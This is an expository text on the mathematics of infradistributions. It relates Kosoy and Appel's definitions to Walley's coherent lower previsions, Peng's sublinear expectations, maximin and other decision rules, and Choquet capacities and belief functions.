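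They switched anyway, mainly because intersections, some products and the natural distance between infradistributions all behave better on the larger class of functions. Appel gave up on the August version after trying for a month to make these constructions work in it. The December version also removes the need for signed measures and makes minimal points easy to find: one lowers the constant as far as possible while staying in the set. In the August version, Appel had to use Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to show that every element of a set lies above a minimal point.

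### Recovering the set from its values

Kosoy and Appel also define an infradistribution without mentioning a-measures, as a functional h that assigns a number to each function. On a finite set of outcomes, the December version requires four things of h:

1. If f ≥ f′ in every outcome, then h(f) ≥ h(f′) (monotonicity).
2. h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p h(f) + (1 − p) h(f′) for p between 0 and 1 (concavity).
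3. h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 (normalisation).
4. There is a constant K such that |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ K sup |f − f′| for all f and f′ (the Lipschitz condition).

The duality theorem states that these functionals correspond one-to-one with the closed, convex, upper-complete, normalised sets of a-measures in which λ is bounded. We get from the set to the functional by taking worst-case values. The December proofs, in *LBIT Proofs 1*, give the formula for the way back:

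H = { (m, b) : b ≥ sup [h(f) − m(f)] },

where the supremum runs over all the functions f. The condition on b is equivalent to m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. In other words, H consists of the a-measures whose value is never below h.

The geometry is easiest to see when there is only one possible outcome. A function is then a single number c, a measure is a single mass λ, and the value of an a-measure is the straight line λc + b. Take the a-measures (1, 0) and (½, ½), which give

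h(c) = min(c, ½c + ½).

The graph of h rises with slope 1 until c = 1, and with slope ½ after that. A straight line with slope λ and constant b never goes below the graph if λ is from ½ to 1 and the line passes through or above the corner, which means λ + b ≥ 1. Steeper lines eventually drop below the graph on the left, and flatter ones drop below it on the right. Of the lines that never go below the graph, those through the corner are the mixtures of the original two, and the others come from raising the constant. Together they make up the December upper completion.

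The August version uses only the part of the graph from c = 0 to c = 1, where h(c) = c. A line needs to be on or above the graph only at the two ends of this segment, so the conditions are b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1. Many more lines meet these conditions, including some that slope downwards (for example, λ = −1 and b = 2), so the August completion is larger.

With more outcomes, the straight lines become planes. The value m(f) + b is a plane over the space of functions, with height b at the zero function and slope m. Taking the lowest value among a family of planes at each point always gives a concave function. Conversely, if h is concave and continuous, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a plane for any f that touches the graph of h at f and never goes below it. The infimum over all the planes above h is therefore h itself, so going from h to H and back loses no information. This is the Legendre–Fenchel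 transform from convex analysis, which is why Kosoy and Appel call the theorem LF-duality.

Monotonicity ensures that the measures have no negative masses. Suppose a plane above h sloped downwards in the direction of some non-negative function f. Along f, 2f, 3f and so on, the plane would fall steadily while h never decreased, so the plane would eventually pass below h, a contradiction.

The Lipschitz condition limits the scale terms, and the smallest K that works is the largest λ among the minimal points. The August definition had a weaker alternative that required only uniform continuity. With one outcome and rewards from 0 to 1, this alternative admits h(c) = √c. The tangent to this curve at c₀ has slope 1/(2√c₀) and height √c₀/2 at zero. As c₀ approaches 0, the slopes grow without limit, so the minimal points have no largest λ. Kosoy and Appel called infradistributions with a bound on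 λ "bounded", and in December they made the bound part of the definition.

### Infinitely many outcomes

In August, Kosoy and Appel assumed that the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as a finite set, the interval from 0 to 1, or the set of infinite bit sequences. The December version covers all Polish spaces, including ones that are not compact, such as the natural numbers and the real line. A space is Polish if it has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point, and its topology can be defined by a metric under which every Cauchy sequence converges.

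On such spaces an infradistribution must meet one more condition. An ordinary probability distribution on the natural numbers has all but a tiny part of its mass on some finite set. The corresponding property for a functional is compact almost-support. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that

|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε sup |f − f′|

whenever f and f′ agree on C. What a function does outside C can then have only a small effect on its value. (A compact set of natural numbers is a finite one.)

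The vacuous lower prevision, h(f) = inf f(n), fails this test on the natural numbers. For any finite set C, the constant function 1 agrees on C with the function that equals 1 on C and 0 elsewhere, but h assigns 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Walley's theory does not require lower previsions to pass this test.

For sets of a-measures, the matching condition is that the measures lie in a compact set. This means that their total mass is bounded and that, for every ε, there is a single compact set outside which each measure has mass at most ε. The set of all probability distributions on the natural numbers fails this condition because it includes distributions concentrated on arbitrarily large numbers.

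The December proof of duality, in *LBIT Proofs 1*, mistakenly assumes that every continuous linear functional on the bounded continuous functions comes from a countably additive measure. That is true on a compact space, but on the natural numbers some of these functionals come from measures that are only finitely additive. Appel later found and repaired the mistake.

Appel gives the limit inferior, h(f) = lim inf f(n), as an example of a functional that is concave, monotone, normalised and Lipschitz but that no set of a-measures produces. It depends only on how f behaves as n grows. Let fₙ equal 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 on all larger numbers, so that h(fₙ) = 1 for every n. If h were the worst-case value over a set of a-measures, every (m, b) in the set would satisfy m(fₙ) + b ≥ 1 for every n. Since m is countably additive, m(fₙ) tends to 0 as n grows, so every b would have to be at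 least 1. Then h(0) would also be at least 1, but h(0) = 0.

Compact almost-support already excludes this functional, so the theorem still holds, with a new proof. Appel also found that the condition had been stricter than necessary. The corrected condition lets the compact set C depend on how large the functions are. For each ε and each bound B, there must be a C such that the functional's values on any two functions that stay between −B and B and agree on C are within ε of each other.

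The functional h(f) = inf [f(n) + n] meets only the corrected condition. For functions between −B and B, numbers above 2B never give the lowest total, so C can be the set of numbers up to 2B. No single finite set C works for every B, because f(n) can be negative enough at a number outside C to outweigh the added n.

Appel proved that the corrected condition amounts to a form of continuity, at least for functionals with K = 1. If a sequence of functions stays within fixed bounds and converges uniformly on every compact set, the functional's values on those functions must converge too. The exact statement uses the topology associated with this kind of convergence. This does not affect the urn or any other example with finitely many outcomes.

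### Five classes of infradistribution

Kosoy and Appel name several special kinds of infradistribution, each of which can be described in terms of h or in terms of the minimal points. The table follows the December definition, where a is any non-negative number and c is any real number. In the first four urn examples, the two a-measures listed generate the set.

| Class | Identity for h | Minimal points | Urn example |
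|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a h(f) | b = 0 | (μ_B, 0) and (2μ_Y, 0) |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 | (μ_B, 0) and (½μ_Y, ½) |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | λ = 1 | (μ_B, 0) and (μ_Y, 0.2) |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a h(f) | λ = 1 and b = 0 | (μ_B, 0) and (μ_Y, 0) |
| Sharp | h(f) = min of f over a compact set C | all probability distributions on C | all distributions on black and yellow |

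*LBIT Proofs 1* proves every row of the table. The proofs generally show that a plane breaking the condition on λ or b would either cut through the graph of h or leave room for a lower plane.

For the homogeneous row, suppose that h(af) = a h(f) and that (m, b) is any element of the set. For every positive a,

h(f) = h(af)/a ≤ (a m(f) + b)/a = m(f) + b/a.

Letting a grow without limit gives h(f) ≤ m(f). The pair (m, 0) therefore also belongs to the set, so a minimal point must have b = 0. Conversely, if every minimal point has b = 0, multiplying f by a multiplies every value by a, including the lowest.

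The argument for the cohomogeneous row is the same, except that it uses rays that start at the constant function 1 instead of 0. Cohomogeneity makes h linear along each of these rays, as homogeneity does along rays that start at 0.

C-additivity follows from the apparently weaker condition that h(c) = c for every constant c. Under that condition, every (m, b) in the set satisfies λc + b ≥ c for all c, where λ is the total mass of m. This fails for large positive c if λ < 1 and for large negative c if λ > 1, so λ = 1. Adding c to f therefore adds c to every m(f) + b, and hence to h(f).

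Any two of the first three properties make an infradistribution crisp. At the minimal points, they correspond to the equations b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1, and any two of these imply the third. In terms of h, homogeneity and C-additivity give

h(c + af) = c + h(af) = c + a h(f).

A homogeneous infradistribution is also crisp if K = 1. Normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1, so λ ≥ 1 when b = 0. Since K = 1 also requires λ ≤ 1, λ must equal 1.

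Infradistributions that are not crisp can give gambles surprising values. In the homogeneous example, a certain loss of 1 has the value −2, because (2μ_Y, 0) doubles every expected value. Appel found it hard to interpret a total mass above 1. A mass below 1 is easier, because it can be read as the probability that the gamble goes ahead. In a cohomogeneous infradistribution, the holder receives exactly 1 if the gamble does not go ahead, as in the coin toss that illustrated (½μ_Y, ½).

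In a C-additive infradistribution, each minimal point is a probability distribution together with a constant that is added to the expectation. In the urn example, the guaranteed value of f is its expectation if all the unknown balls are black, and its expectation plus 0.2 if they are all yellow. Because the constant can differ between distributions, one can think of such an infradistribution as a fuzzy set, to which distributions belong in different degrees. A crisp infradistribution is called "crisp" because it either includes a distribution, and guarantees no more than the expectation under it, or leaves it out and guarantees nothing if it is the true one.

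A crisp infradistribution is sharp if it equals the vacuous lower prevision relative to C. In the urn example, the lower prevision of each gamble is the smaller of its payoffs on black and yellow. Like a probability distribution that puts all its mass on one point, a sharp infradistribution is not a mixture of different members of its class.

The crisp example in the table is the urn's credal set. Its minimal points are the pairs (μ, 0) with μ on the segment from μ_B to μ_Y, so h(f) is the lower expectation of f over the credal set.

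## Why crisp infradistributions are coherent lower previsions

Crisp infradistributions and coherent lower previsions both give each function its lowest expectation over a set of probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy noted in December 2020 that the two correspond. On a finite set of outcomes, such as the colours in Ellsberg's urn, a few lines of algebra prove that they are the same. On infinite sets, whether they match depends on which functions we allow and whether the probabilities are countably additive.

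### The proof from the axioms

Let h be a crisp infradistribution. It is monotone and concave, and for every function f, every constant c and every a ≥ 0,

h(c + af) = c + a h(f).

Walley's three axioms follow from these properties. Setting a = 0 gives h(c) = c. Since f is never below the constant inf f, monotonicity gives h(f) ≥ h(inf f) = inf f, which is the axiom of accepting sure gains. Setting c = 0 gives positive homogeneity. For superadditivity, write f + g as twice the average of f and g, then apply homogeneity and concavity:

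h(f + g) = 2h(½f + ½g) ≥ 2[½h(f) + ½h(g)] = h(f) + h(g).

For the other direction, let L be a coherent lower prevision. We have already derived monotonicity and constant additivity from Walley's axioms. Constant additivity and homogeneity give L(c + af) = c + aL(f), which includes L(0) = 0 and L(1) = 1. Concavity comes from superadditivity and homogeneity:

L(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ L(pf) + L((1 − p)g) = pL(f) + (1 − p)L(g).

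The Lipschitz condition holds with K = 1, because if two gambles never differ by more than δ, their prices also differ by at most δ. L therefore meets every requirement for a crisp infradistribution on a finite set.

Concavity alone does not imply superadditivity. The infradistribution generated by (μ_B, 0) and (½μ_Y, ½) is concave, but it assigns the same value, ½, to one bet on black and to two such bets together. Someone who used these values as buying prices would pay up to ½ for each bet separately but no more than ½ for the pair. Walley calls such prices incoherent.

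The crisp identity also makes the choice between the August and December definitions unimportant here. We can shift and rescale any bounded function so that its values lie between 0 and 1, and the identity determines how its worst-case value changes. So a crisp infradistribution's values on functions between 0 and 1 determine all its other values.

### The credal set inside the infradistribution

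Let H be the set of a-measures corresponding to h. Because h is homogeneous, every (m, b) in H satisfies m(f) ≥ h(f) for every f, as we saw earlier. Because h is C-additive, every such m is a probability distribution.

The same inequality defines Walley's set M(L). So H consists of the pairs (μ, b) with μ in M(h) and any b ≥ 0, and its minimal points are the pairs (μ, 0). For the urn, M(h) is the line segment from μ_B to μ_Y, and H is a strip that extends upward from this segment without limit. Walley's credal set is the bottom edge of the strip, and upper completion adds the rest without changing any price.

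M(h) is convex and closed because linear inequalities define it. On a finite set of outcomes, it is also compact, because it is closed and probabilities lie between 0 and 1. On an infinite set, compactness is an extra restriction.

### Continuous gambles and all gambles

Kosoy and Appel's infradistributions assign values only to bounded continuous functions, whereas Walley's theory covers all bounded functions. Sums and multiples of continuous functions are continuous, so coherence on this smaller domain is still equivalent to the three axioms, and the algebra above still works. The two theories differ on discontinuous gambles, which on the interval from 0 to 1 include every bet on an event except bets on the impossible event and the certain event.

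Suppose a point is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the price of each continuous gamble is its integral. These prices form both a coherent lower prevision on the continuous functions and a crisp infradistribution with a single minimal point, (μ, 0), where μ is Lebesgue measure, the ordinary measure of length. A bet that the point is irrational wins with probability 1 under μ, because the rational numbers are countable and so have total length 0.

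Natural extension gives a different answer. Any package of continuous gambles is itself a continuous gamble, so the natural extension of a gamble g is the highest price of a continuous gamble that never pays more than g. A continuous gamble that never pays more than the bet on the irrationals pays at most 0 at every rational point. Rational points lie arbitrarily close to every point, so by continuity the gamble pays at most 0 everywhere, and the lower price of the bet is 0. Similarly, a continuous gamble that always pays at least as much as the bet pays at least 1 everywhere, so the upper price is 1. The prices of continuous gambles therefore give no information about whether the point is irrational.

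Denk, Kupper and Nendel (2015) study this extension in its upper form in *Kolmogorov type and general extension results for nonlinear expectations*, and show that it is the envelope of all the finitely additive probabilities that agree with the original prices. In our example, one of those probabilities must give the irrationals probability 0, even though it agrees with Lebesgue measure on every continuous function.

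We can construct a linear prevision that agrees with the integral on every continuous gamble but gives the rationals probability 1. For each n, we average a gamble's payoffs at the points 1/n, 2/n, …, n/n. If the gamble is continuous, these averages approach its integral. If it is the bet on the rationals, every average is 1, because all the points are rational. For some other gambles the averages have no limit, so we use a Banach limit. This is a linear rule that gives every bounded sequence a number between its lim inf and its lim sup, and that gives the same number when the first term is removed. Applying it to each gamble's averages yields the linear prevision.

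This kind of ambiguity is common. A distribution function records, for each x, the probability that the outcome is at most x. *Finitely additive extensions of distribution functions and moment sequences* shows that in general infinitely many finitely additive probabilities have the same distribution function. The previsions of continuous gambles, however, can be determined from moments alone. For the uniform point, the expected values of x, x², x³ and so on are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and a theorem of Miranda, de Cooman and Quaeghebeur implies that these numbers determine the linear prevision of every continuous gamble on [0, 1].

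Walley's theory allows a price of 1 for the irrationals. A person can add that price as a further assessment, or can start from the Lebesgue measure of every measurable set. Miranda notes that natural extension then gives each nonmeasurable set its inner measure, the largest measure of any measurable set inside it. Coherence does not require countable additivity, but a person may adopt it as an additional commitment.

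Kosoy and Appel build that commitment into the set of measures. One can value a discontinuous but measurable gamble by taking its lowest expectation over the countably additive measures in the credal set. Denk and colleagues prove that this is the only extension whose upper expectation respects the limits of increasing sequences of bounded measurable functions and of decreasing sequences that start from continuous functions.

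Without the second property there can be many extensions. Denk and colleagues give an example that corresponds to complete ignorance about a point in [0, 1], where the lower prevision of a continuous gamble is its minimum. One extension takes the infimum over all points, and another takes the infimum over all points except ½. They agree on continuous gambles, because the payoff at ½ is the limit of the payoffs nearby. But a bet that pays 1 if the point is not ½, and 0 otherwise, has lower prevision 0 under the first extension and 1 under the second. An infradistribution therefore cannot represent the beliefs of someone who has ruled out ½ and knows nothing else. Its set of measures must be closed, and the point mass at ½ is a limit of point masses at other points.

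Appel considered allowing all bounded measurable functions, which would let an agent update on any measurable event. The sets would then have to include finitely additive measures. Appel expected these to cause technical problems throughout the theory, and so used only continuous functions.

A countably additive measure always has a finitely additive extension to all of Walley's gambles, but not always a countably additive one. Denk and colleagues cite a result of Bierlein's which implies, under the continuum hypothesis, that no countably additive probability on all subsets of [0, 1] gives every countable set probability 0. Lebesgue measure gives every countable set probability 0, so under that hypothesis it has no countably additive extension to all subsets.

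### Countable additivity on compact spaces

The distinction between finite and countable additivity doesn't matter if we consider only continuous functions on a compact metric space. This follows from the Riesz representation theorem, which *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) proves in this setting. By this theorem, every linear functional that is non-negative on non-negative continuous functions is the integral with respect to exactly one countably additive measure.

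For example, the linear prevision we built from a Banach limit is only finitely additive as a probability on all subsets of [0, 1], since it gives each rational number probability 0 but the set of all rationals probability 1. Restricted to continuous gambles, it is the ordinary integral, so the measure given by the Riesz theorem is Lebesgue measure.

The argument needs compactness for Dini's theorem, which *Continuous integration logic* (2019) uses in its own proof. On a compact space, let f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … be continuous functions whose values fall to 0 at every point. For any ε > 0, the points where fₙ is at least ε form a compact set, and these sets shrink as n grows. No point belongs to all of them, so one of them must be empty. For that n and every later one, fₙ is below ε everywhere, and so is its expectation. The expectations therefore fall to 0, which is the continuity that countable additivity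 needs.

On a compact metric space, then, the crisp infradistributions are exactly the coherent lower previsions on the continuous functions. Compact almost-support holds automatically, because the whole space can serve as the compact set. Restricting a coherent lower prevision on all gambles to the continuous ones gives a crisp infradistribution, but many lower previsions can give the same crisp infradistribution.

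### The natural numbers and Peng's regularity condition

Every function on the natural numbers is continuous, so on this space the functionals in both theories are defined on the same gambles. But the space isn't compact, and some coherent lower previsions on it are not infradistributions. For example, the vacuous lower prevision, inf f(n), is not an infradistribution because it lacks compact almost-support.

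A Banach limit also fails. Applied directly to the payoffs f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, it is a linear prevision, so it is precise and gives every gamble the same buying and selling price. It prices a bet on the even numbers at ½, because the bets on even and odd numbers add up to 1 and have the same price, each being the other shifted by one place. The constant function 1 has price 1, but a function that equals 1 on a finite set and 0 elsewhere has price 0, however large the set. So Kosoy and Appel's definition excludes some of de Finetti's precise expectations as well as some of Walley's imprecise ones.

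Shige Peng arrived at equivalent conditions from the theory of financial risk and random processes. *Tightness, weak compactness of nonlinear expectations and application to CLT* (Peng, 2010) defines a sublinear expectation as a functional that is monotone and subadditive, leaves constants unchanged and is homogeneous for non-negative multiples. Walley's upper previsions on a linear space have the same properties, and the conjugacy relation L(f) = −U(−f) turns these into the properties of a coherent lower prevision.

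Peng calls a sublinear expectation regular if, whenever a sequence of bounded continuous functions decreases to 0 at every point, their expectations also decrease to 0. Neither of the two examples on the natural numbers is regular. Let fₙ equal 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 on all larger ones. As n grows, fₙ decreases to 0 at every number, but its upper expectation in the vacuous case and its Banach limit are both 1 for every n.

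Peng states that the upper expectation of a set of probability distributions on a complete separable metric space is regular exactly when the set is relatively compact, meaning that its closure is compact. *A Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations* (2022) relies on the same criterion for Polish spaces. By Prohorov's theorem, relative compactness is equivalent to tightness, which means that for every ε > 0, some compact subset of the space has probability greater than 1 − ε under every distribution in the set.

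Denk and colleagues give a short proof that tightness implies regularity. For any ε > 0, tightness gives a compact set outside which no distribution puts more than ε of its mass. Inside this set, Dini's theorem makes the decreasing functions uniformly small. Outside it, the functions may stay large, but they add at most ε times the maximum of the first function to each expectation.

For crisp infradistributions, tightness is equivalent to compact almost-support. Suppose every distribution in the set gives the outside of a compact set C a probability of at most ε. If f and f′ agree on C, their expectations under each distribution differ by at most ε sup |f − f′|, so their worst-case values also differ by at most that much. Conversely, suppose a compact set C meets Kosoy and Appel's condition for ε. Take continuous functions that equal 1 on C and drop to 0 ever more steeply outside it. Applying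 the condition to each of them and the constant function 1 shows that their worst-case values are at least 1 − ε. In the limit, every distribution gives C a probability of at least 1 − ε. The converse needs only functions with values from 0 to 1, so Appel's original condition and the corrected one agree for crisp infradistributions.

A crisp infradistribution on a Polish space is therefore one of Peng's regular sublinear expectations with the sign reversed. The condition still allows a good deal of ignorance. For instance, the distributions on the natural numbers with a mean of at most 10 form a closed, convex set. The set is also tight, because none of these distributions gives the numbers above N a probability of more than 10/N, so it defines a crisp infradistribution. Peng uses a bound of this kind to prove a central limit theorem for sublinear expectations, where the bound stops probability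 from escaping to infinity.

### The same beliefs, different choices

An infra-Bayesian and a follower of Walley can have the same lower prevision L and still choose differently. Infra-Bayesian agents use maximin, which ranks all options, whereas Walley's preference relation leaves some pairs unranked. In Walley's approach, a person strictly prefers f to g if L(f − g) > 0, and an option is maximal if the person strictly prefers no other available option to it. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows an option if it has the highest expectation under at least one distribution in the credal set.

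In Ellsberg's first choice, maximin selects the bet on red. But exchanging either bet for the other has a lower prevision of −1/3, so both bets are maximal. Both are also E-admissible, since red is at least as good when q ≤ 1/3 and black is at least as good when q ≥ 1/3. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options.

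The second choice, between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, gives the same result. Both bets pay 1 on yellow, so exchanging one for the other has the same effect as exchanging a bet on black for a bet on red. Maximality depends only on the difference in payoff between the two bets, so it treats the two choices alike. Under maximin, the payoff on yellow matters because it changes which composition of the urn is the worst. Maximin therefore produces Ellsberg's pattern, whereas the other two rules permit it along with every other combination of choices.

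All three rules can disagree when there is a third option. In the earlier choice between a bet on black, a bet on yellow and a guaranteed payment of 0.1, maximin selects only the payment and E-admissibility allows only the two bets. Maximality allows all three options, because exchanging the payment for either bet could lose 0.1 in expectation.

Troffaes counts this kind of case against maximality, because tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets is better than the payment whatever the urn contains. This objection never applies to an E-admissible option, because it is the best option under some distribution, and no random mixture of the others has a higher expectation under that distribution. When the person may randomise freely, the set of options becomes convex, so maximality and E-admissibility coincide again.

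Maximin never contradicts Walley's strict preferences, so the option it selects is always maximal. One can therefore see maximin as a way to narrow down the options that Walley's prices don't rule out.

The case for maximin is that it usually leaves a single option, and an artificial agent has to do something. It also provides a guarantee. Troffaes compares it to a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution for the player, in which the maximin option is the best available. Maximality can leave several options, and adding a small bonus to one of them may not settle the choice. If the payoff of the bet on red increases by 0.3, the bet on black is still maximal, because the lower prevision of exchanging the bet on black for the bet on red rises only from −1/3 to −1/30, which is still negative.

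Critics of maximin, including Walley, usually call it too conservative because it depends only on the worst distribution. It also gives a definite answer even to someone who knows nothing, so the answer does not show how much evidence supports it. Under maximality and E-admissibility, a smaller credal set can only remove options. Suppose we learn that at least 45 of the balls in Ellsberg's urn are black. Black now has a lower expectation of ½, and both rules drop red and keep black. Maximin, by contrast, switches from red to black, which it had previously rejected.

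Maximin causes more trouble when decisions come in sequence. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, describe a walker who must decide whether to take a waterproof and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. The walker could compare every complete plan at the start, or work backwards, first settling what to do after each possible forecast and then deciding whether the newspaper is worth its price. They prove that, when every outcome has positive probability under every distribution in the credal set, the two methods always select the same plans under maximality and E-admissibility. Under maximin, the two methods can select different plans.

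## Choquet capacities and beliefs about events

For a Bayesian, the probabilities of events determine the expectation of every gamble. Walley, Kosoy and Appel start from gambles instead. A third approach, due to the mathematician Gustave Choquet, starts from events but doesn't require the probabilities of disjoint events to add up to the probability of their union. On a finite set of outcomes, this approach produces some but not all crisp infradistributions.

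### Capacities

A capacity v assigns each event a number, with v(∅) = 0, v(Ω) = 1 and v(A) ≤ v(B) whenever A is contained in B. In *Special Cases*, Destercke and Dubois (2014) justify the last condition by noting that B happens whenever A does, so nobody should be more confident in A than in B.

The lower probabilities of any credal set form a capacity v. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, v is 1/3 for red-or-yellow, 2/3 for black-or-yellow, and 0 for black alone or yellow alone.

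Not every capacity comes from a credal set. Suppose a capacity v on three outcomes is 0 for each single outcome and 0.8 for each pair. Under any distribution, the probabilities of the three pairs add up to 2, because each outcome belongs to two pairs. If each pair had probability at least 0.8, they would add up to at least 2.4, so no distribution gives every event at least its value under v.

A stronger condition rules this out. A capacity is 2-monotone if, for all events A and B,

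v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

Equivalently, adding an outcome to an event raises v by at least as much as adding it to any subset of that event. In the urn, adding yellow to the empty set raises v by 0, but adding it to black raises v by 2/3. Destercke and Dubois note that every 2-monotone capacity is the lower probability of some credal set.

The converse is false, as *Uncertainty measures* (2021) points out. Suppose we toss a fair coin and, independently, a bent coin that lands heads with unknown probability q. The fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, and the two coins match with probability 1/2 whatever q is. At least one of these events happens with probability 1 − q/2, which can be as low as 1/2. Both happen with probability q/2, which can be as low as 0. The left-hand side of the inequality is therefore 1/2 and the right-hand side is 1.

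### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral turns a capacity into a valuation of gambles. For a gamble f with no negative payoffs, it is

∫ v({ω : f(ω) ≥ t}) dt,

where t runs from 0 to infinity. If some payoffs are negative, we first add a constant to make them all non-negative, and subtract it from the result.

The gamble worth 6 on red, 3 on black and 9 on yellow can be split into horizontal layers. It pays at least 3 on every outcome, which contributes 3 × 1. The next 3 units are paid only on red and yellow, which contributes 3 × 1/3. The last 3 units are paid only on yellow, which contributes 3 × 0. The total is 4, the same as the natural extension we found earlier.

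This agreement depends on 2-monotonicity. *A Discrete Choquet Integral for Ordered Systems* (2011) states that the Choquet integral is concave exactly when v is 2-monotone.

Suppose the Choquet integral is concave. It is also positively homogeneous, so it is superadditive. Unit bets on A and B together pay 2 on A ∩ B, 1 on the rest of A ∪ B, and 0 elsewhere, so the integral of the combined gamble is v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B). The separate bets have integrals v(A) and v(B). Superadditivity therefore gives v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B), which is the definition of 2-monotonicity.

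For the other direction, suppose that v is 2-monotone. We add the outcomes one at a time, in any order, and give each a probability equal to the amount by which it raises v. Under the resulting distribution p, every event A has probability at least v(A), because if we had added only the outcomes in A, in the same order, each would have joined a smaller set and so raised v by no more.

If the order runs from the highest payoff of f to the lowest, each layer of f lies over a set of the first outcomes in the order, and p gives this set exactly its value under v. The expectation of f under p therefore equals the Choquet integral. Any other distribution that gives every event at least its value under v gives each layer at least as much, so the Choquet integral is the lowest expectation over the credal set of these distributions. This makes it concave.

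The distributions built this way are the corners of the credal set. With n outcomes there are n! orders, but several orders can give the same distribution. For the urn, three of the six orders give μ_B and the other three give μ_Y.

On a finite set of outcomes, the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity is therefore a crisp infradistribution. The Choquet integral of any other capacity is not an infradistribution of any kind, because every infradistribution is concave. The lower probabilities for the two coins still have a natural extension, which is a crisp infradistribution, but it differs from their Choquet integral. Consider a gamble that pays 1 if the fair coin lands heads and another 1 if the coins match. Its expectation is 1 for every q, but its Choquet integral is 1/2.

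In economics, *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) used the Choquet integral to extend expected utility theory to cases like Ellsberg's. With the urn's lower probabilities, maximizing the integral gives the same choices as maximin. The urn's upper probabilities also form a capacity, but it is not 2-monotone. With these, the integral is the upper expectation, which favours black over red and red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow, the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern. The upper expectation is not concave, because it values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at 2/3 each but an equal mixture of the two at only 1/3.

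### Comonotonic additivity

Two gambles f and g are comonotonic if they never rank two outcomes in opposite ways:

(f(s) − f(t))(g(s) − g(t)) ≥ 0 for all outcomes s and t.

Bets on black and on yellow are not comonotonic, because each can pay when the other does not. They hedge each other, so although each has a lower expectation of 0, the two together have a lower expectation of 2/3. Bets on black and on black-or-yellow are comonotonic, and their lower expectations of 0 and 2/3 add up to the lower expectation of the two together, which is 2/3.

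The Choquet integral is always additive for comonotonic gambles. A single ordering of the outcomes sorts the values of both gambles and of their sum, so all three integrals are expectations under the same distribution.

Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* (1986) proved that comonotonic additivity characterises Choquet integrals among continuous functionals. On a finite set, this holds because every gamble is a sum of multiples of bets on nested events, and such bets are comonotonic. If a functional is additive over comonotonic gambles, its values on bets therefore determine its value on every gamble. The capacity of an event is the functional's value on the bet on that event.

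A comonotonically additive infradistribution h must be crisp. Every gamble f is comonotonic with itself, so h(2f) = 2h(f), and repeating the argument and using continuity gives h(af) = a h(f) for every a ≥ 0. Constants are comonotonic with every gamble and h(1) = 1, so h(c + f) = h(c) + h(f) = c + h(f). On a finite set, the infradistributions that come from capacities are therefore exactly the comonotonically additive ones.

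Škulj (2022), in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities*, derives this additivity from a more general fact. The lower expectations of two gambles add whenever the same distribution in the credal set is the worst for both. If the lower probability is 2-monotone, comonotonic gambles share a worst distribution. In the coin example, the bets on "at least one of the two events" and "both events" are comonotonic, but the worst case is q = 1 for one bet and q = 0 for the other.

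### Different credal sets with the same event probabilities

Even when the lower probabilities are 2-monotone, they may not determine the credal set they came from. Suppose the possible outcomes are a, b and c, and someone knows only that a is at least as probable as b. The credal set then contains every distribution on {a, b, c} with p(a) ≥ p(b).

The event {a, c} has lower probability 1/2, because b can have probability up to 1/2. The whole set has lower probability 1. Every other event has lower probability 0, because it leaves out a or c, and all the probability can be on the outcome it leaves out.

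These numbers require only that p(b) ≤ 1/2, so they also allow the distribution (0, 1/2, 1/2), which makes b more probable than a. The original judgement is lost. A gamble that pays 1 on a, −1 on b and 0 on c has expectation p(a) − p(b), so its lower prevision is 0 in the original credal set. Its Choquet integral is lower. Adding 1 to every payoff gives 2, 0 and 1. The layer over {a, c} then contributes 1/2 and the layer over {a} contributes 0, so subtracting the 1 leaves −1/2.

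We can coherently price this gamble in infinitely many ways without changing the price of any bet on an event. A weighted average of the original lower prevision and the Choquet integral is coherent and leaves the lower probability of every event unchanged. Varying the weights gives any price from −1/2 to 0. Miranda gives this kind of ambiguity as the reason Walley's theory is about gambles in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* contrasts it with de Finetti's theory, in which a complete set of fair prices for events determines a single probability function.

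Infradistributions also assign values to gambles, so they can represent the judgement that a is at least as probable as b. An agent that stored only the lower probabilities of events would lose that judgement.

### Belief functions and sharp infradistributions

Some 2-monotone capacities satisfy a stronger condition called total monotonicity. For additive probabilities, the inclusion–exclusion formula gives the probability of a union by adding the probabilities of the events, subtracting those of their pairwise intersections, adding those of their three-way intersections, and so on. A capacity v is totally monotone if, for any finite number of events, v of their union is at least the value this formula gives when v replaces the probability. Dempster–Shafer theory calls totally monotone capacities belief functions.

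On a finite set, a belief function amounts to an ordinary probability distribution over non-empty sets of outcomes. Each set E has a mass m(E) ≥ 0, the masses add up to 1, and

v(A) = Σ m(E), summed over the sets E contained in A.

Destercke and Dubois illustrate this with an unreliable watch that fails with probability ε. The time is the one shown if the watch works, but could be anything if it has failed. The time shown therefore has mass 1 − ε, and the set of all possible times has mass ε.

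The urn's lower probabilities are also a belief function, with mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. For any belief function, the Choquet integral of f is the average of its lowest payoffs on these sets:

Σ m(E) × min of f over E.

For the urn, this is the familiar r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y).

A Dempster–Shafer belief function assigns a number to each event. The 2020 infra-Bayesian posts use the same term for an unrelated object, a map from policies to sets of a-measures, where a policy specifies what an agent does after each possible history. Each policy needs its own set because what the agent might observe can depend on what it does, for example on which of two urns it draws from.

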